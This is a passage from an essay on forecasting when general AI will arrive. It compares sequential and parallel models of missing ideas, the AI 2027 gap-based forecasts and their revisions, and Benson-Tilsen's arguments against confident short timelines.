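Now suppose it needs twenty smaller pieces, each of which takes a year on average, and researchers can't start on one until they have finished the one before. The mean is still 20 years, but the chance of finishing within five is about one in three million, because researchers would have to be lucky with nearly all of the pieces.

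In a third case, twenty teams search at once, each for a different piece, and each piece takes two years to find on average. The first success comes quickly because all twenty teams are searching, but by the time one piece remains, only one team is still searching. The average time until the last piece is found is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20), or about 7.2 years.

| Missing pieces | Mean wait | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
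|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | 20 years | 22% | 39% | 53% |
| Twenty in sequence | 20 years | 1 in 3 million | 0.3% | 12% |
| Twenty in parallel | 7.2 years | 18% | 87% | 99% |

The number of missing pieces matters much more if they come in sequence than if they come in parallel. Going from twenty pieces to forty doubles the mean wait from 20 years to 40 in sequence, but only raises it from 7.2 years to 8.6 in parallel. Many engineering tricks can be developed in parallel, since one team can teach a model to use Excel while another improves its memory. Scientific ideas more often depend on earlier ones.

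Speed can matter as much as order. If AI systems took over the work and finished four pieces a year in sequence, the mean wait would fall to five years, and the chance of finishing within five years would rise from one in three million to 53%.

Robin Hanson told AI Impacts in an interview that if general AI arrives in one lump and the mean wait is two centuries, there is a 1-in-200 chance of it every year, including next year. He considered half a percent high enough to justify preparing. If progress is less lumpy, he said, general AI will take about two centuries, perhaps 10% more or less. In the sequence model, a spread of 10% corresponds to about 100 equal steps, because the spread as a share of the mean is one divided by the square root of the number of steps.

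The models also differ in how the expected wait changes over time. If one idea is missing and ten years pass without anyone finding it, the expected wait is still 20 years, whereas if twenty pieces have to be found one after another, ten years of ordinary progress cut the wait to about ten. Steady progress should therefore encourage people who think many pieces are missing more than people who think only one is.

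### Adding up the gaps

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written to support the scenario, estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". By the paper's definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Such a system would still be narrower than general AI, since it need not decide which experiments are worth running.

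Their preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", is a real version of the arithmetic of missing pieces. It begins by predicting when AI will match roughly the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks with automatic scores. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take at the 2024 rate of progress. Each milestone repeats the one before it and adds a difficulty, so the system has to pass them in order. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates for the same list. These are the medians in months:

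| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests and clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

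The medians add up to roughly 43, 33 and 75 months, although the median total is usually somewhat higher than this sum when the estimates have long upper tails. The model then shortens these times because it assumes that AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Its median forecasts were December 2028 from Lifland's estimates, 2027 from Jurkovic's and 2032 from FutureSearch's.

The third gap is the most relevant to engineering tricks, since tests and precise instructions are help that people now supply. Lifland's range for it was 0.8 to 45 months. He thought an AI able to handle long, checkable projects should have little trouble with vague ones. But progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effects on real work were smaller than he expected.

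Adding up many independent steps gives a fairly narrow range of dates, but Lifland's 80% range stretched from December 2025 to beyond 2050. This is partly because his individual estimates were wide, and partly because he and Jurkovic assumed the gaps were correlated, so that if one proves hard, the others probably will too. That assumption is sensible, because one missing ability, such as learning on the job, could cause several gaps.

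FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* endorses the method, but FutureSearch's forecast came out about three years later than Lifland's with the same list. After allowing for factors outside the model, FutureSearch moved its median to November 2033. Forecasters who agree on what is missing can therefore still differ by years if they disagree on how long each piece will take.

*Comments on AI 2027* makes the more basic objection that people are bad at guessing what a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A reply points out that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what general AI would need, but accepts chess as a warning, since people once thought only a general AI could master it. The model includes a row for anything not on the list, but that row makes up only about an eighth of Lifland's total. How much this matters depends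 on how often crossing a gap reveals another. If it happens half the time on average, a list of twenty grows to forty in total, and if it happens every time, the list never gets shorter.

### How the forecasts moved

Lifland revised his forecast in May 2025, mainly to allow more for diminishing returns in software research, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development and made the median about nine months too early. Neither change came from a new view of what AI systems lacked.

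The AI Futures Project then based its forecast on trends instead of the list of gaps. Its new model forecasts when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first the model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months.

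In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. It added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simple uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would put the automated coder in spring 2028.

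Uplift reflects every missing ability that slows engineers down, even one nobody has named, so this method doesn't need a complete list of them. But it can be too optimistic if the last tasks are much harder than the rest. A setting in the full model determines whether AI masters coding tasks nearly all at once or leaves a long tail of tasks it can't do. If the "made of tricks" reading is right about coding, the tail is long, and a high uplift could come years before full automation.

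Lifland also allowed for unknown problems. In 2025 he set his overall median at 2030, later than his model's December 2028, and he now considers 2030 the better estimate. His colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% for similar reasons. Adjusting the overall forecast like this may account for undiscovered gaps better than adding another item to a list.

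The group also checks its scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

The largest revision came in November. METR, which had studied Anthropic from the inside, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. These forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.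 In August Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that evidence about AI research doesn't show how hard the next step is. People who expect a long wait often grant that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that the resulting system will master fields where data is hard to collect. METR's report has no evidence on whether it will, and faster progress in AI research doesn't supply what they think is missing in those fields.

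Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the typical answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. He calculates that this implies a gain of only about 1.3-fold. But the two companies may differ, and guesses about hypothetical trades, like informal polls, are rough evidence.

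Other forecasters disagree less than this dispute suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% but not far below, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Cautious forecasts have also been wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little, while company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic.

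### Benson-Tilsen's case against confident short timelines

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who works on reducing the risk from AI, thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas and that people have few of them. By general AI he means a system that works out how to work things out, and so can change the world as much as humanity has. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, he argues as follows:

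1. Evolution found the ideas behind human intelligence through a very long and varied search.
2. People have found few of these ideas, and the ones they have are not very impressive.
3. Current models do poorly on truly new tasks, need far more data than people, and fail at things that a person with their knowledge could easily do.
4. Their success on a growing range of tasks is therefore weak evidence that they are close to a strong mind.

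He thinks people who are confident of an early date for general AI assume, without saying so, that success will keep spreading from familiar tasks to new ones. He wants them to explain why it should.

His essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* also criticises the claim that general AI needs only one more thing, such as memory or continual learning. A working example of an idea may be much weaker than the idea in general. AlphaZero used self-play, for instance, but competition among evolving animals is a far richer kind of self-play. This objection applies to plans for assembling general AI from existing parts. Notes plus periodic fine-tuning may count as continual learning and still lack most of what makes human learning useful.

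In the essay, Benson-Tilsen gives a 3–10% chance of general AI within 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075, but stresses that these are rough guesses. He suggests modelling the wait as a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the total time taken by a given number of steps in sequence, and a mixture is needed because nobody knows how many steps there are.

Suppose, as an invented example of such a mixture, that each insight takes four years on average and that 2, 5 or 20 are equally likely to be missing. The chance of finding them all within ten years is 71% for two insights, 11% for five and practically zero for twenty, so the overall chance is 27%. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from the case where only two are missing. If the need for tricks lowered the probability of that case from a third to a quarter, with the difference split equally between the other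 two, the overall chance would fall to 22%. A forecaster can be almost certain that twenty missing insights would take decades and still think an early date has a real chance.

During the debate, an audience member named Mateusz compared progress in AI to whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a remedy for each shortcoming of language models but should expect many more that nobody had described. Demski replied that AI developers can keep fixing shortcomings as they appear. If an attempt to make a model more capable fails, the developers lose time and money but can try again, whereas in safety the first missed problem may be fatal. AI also needs only the abilities that matter for AI research before it can take over the work of fixing itself.

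This is a good answer if each remedy takes weeks, but it leaves open how long new remedies will be needed. Demski admits that his own forecast depends on whom he has been talking to. He expects superintelligence in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen, and in less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo. Both men know the field well, so arguments about missing ideas evidently leave a lot of room for judgement.

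Events since the debate have weakened the third step of Benson-Tilsen's argument. Demski had agreed that language models made basic errors when he asked them to prove new theorems. But in 2026, as Patel notes, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Benson-Tilsen's central concern is whether AI can come up with its own concepts, and that remains partly open because such systems still show little ability to ask new questions. But he now has to explain why AI didn't need the missing ideas to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

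### Observations that would separate the readings

Future evidence will be more useful if people agree beforehand on what would count against each view. The dates and thresholds in these tests are arbitrary, but forecasters could set them now.

- Office work without special fixes. If general AI is near, a model released by the end of 2027 should meet Epoch AI's standard on most of its office tasks with only a general-purpose harness. The prediction fails if the best model still needs instructions or repairs specific to the task on more than half of them.
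- Learning a private job. The view that a human-like learner is missing fails if, at most of ten firms, agents that rely on notes and periodic fine-tuning keep pace with new employees for six months.
- Unlisted gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic's list predicts that a system which passes all six named milestones will be a superhuman coder, or very nearly one. It fails if the problems that nobody listed take longer to solve than the named ones did.
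- Spread beyond AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that automates AI research to lead quickly to expert AI in every white-collar field. Their view fails if, two years after a company stops needing human researchers, its systems still can't do ordinary legal or editing work because nobody has collected the right data. Tadepalli's doubt fails if those systems master such work within months.
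- Unfamiliar video games. Ege Erdil predicts, according to Patel, that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. One game that ordinary players finish and the best general agent can't would prove him wrong. If the agent succeeds only with software written for that game, the result supports the "further off" reading.
- Training environments after automation. The "made of tricks" reading fails if, once general AI does most knowledge work, its developers cut their spending on environments by nine tenths and the system still learns new kinds of work as well as before.
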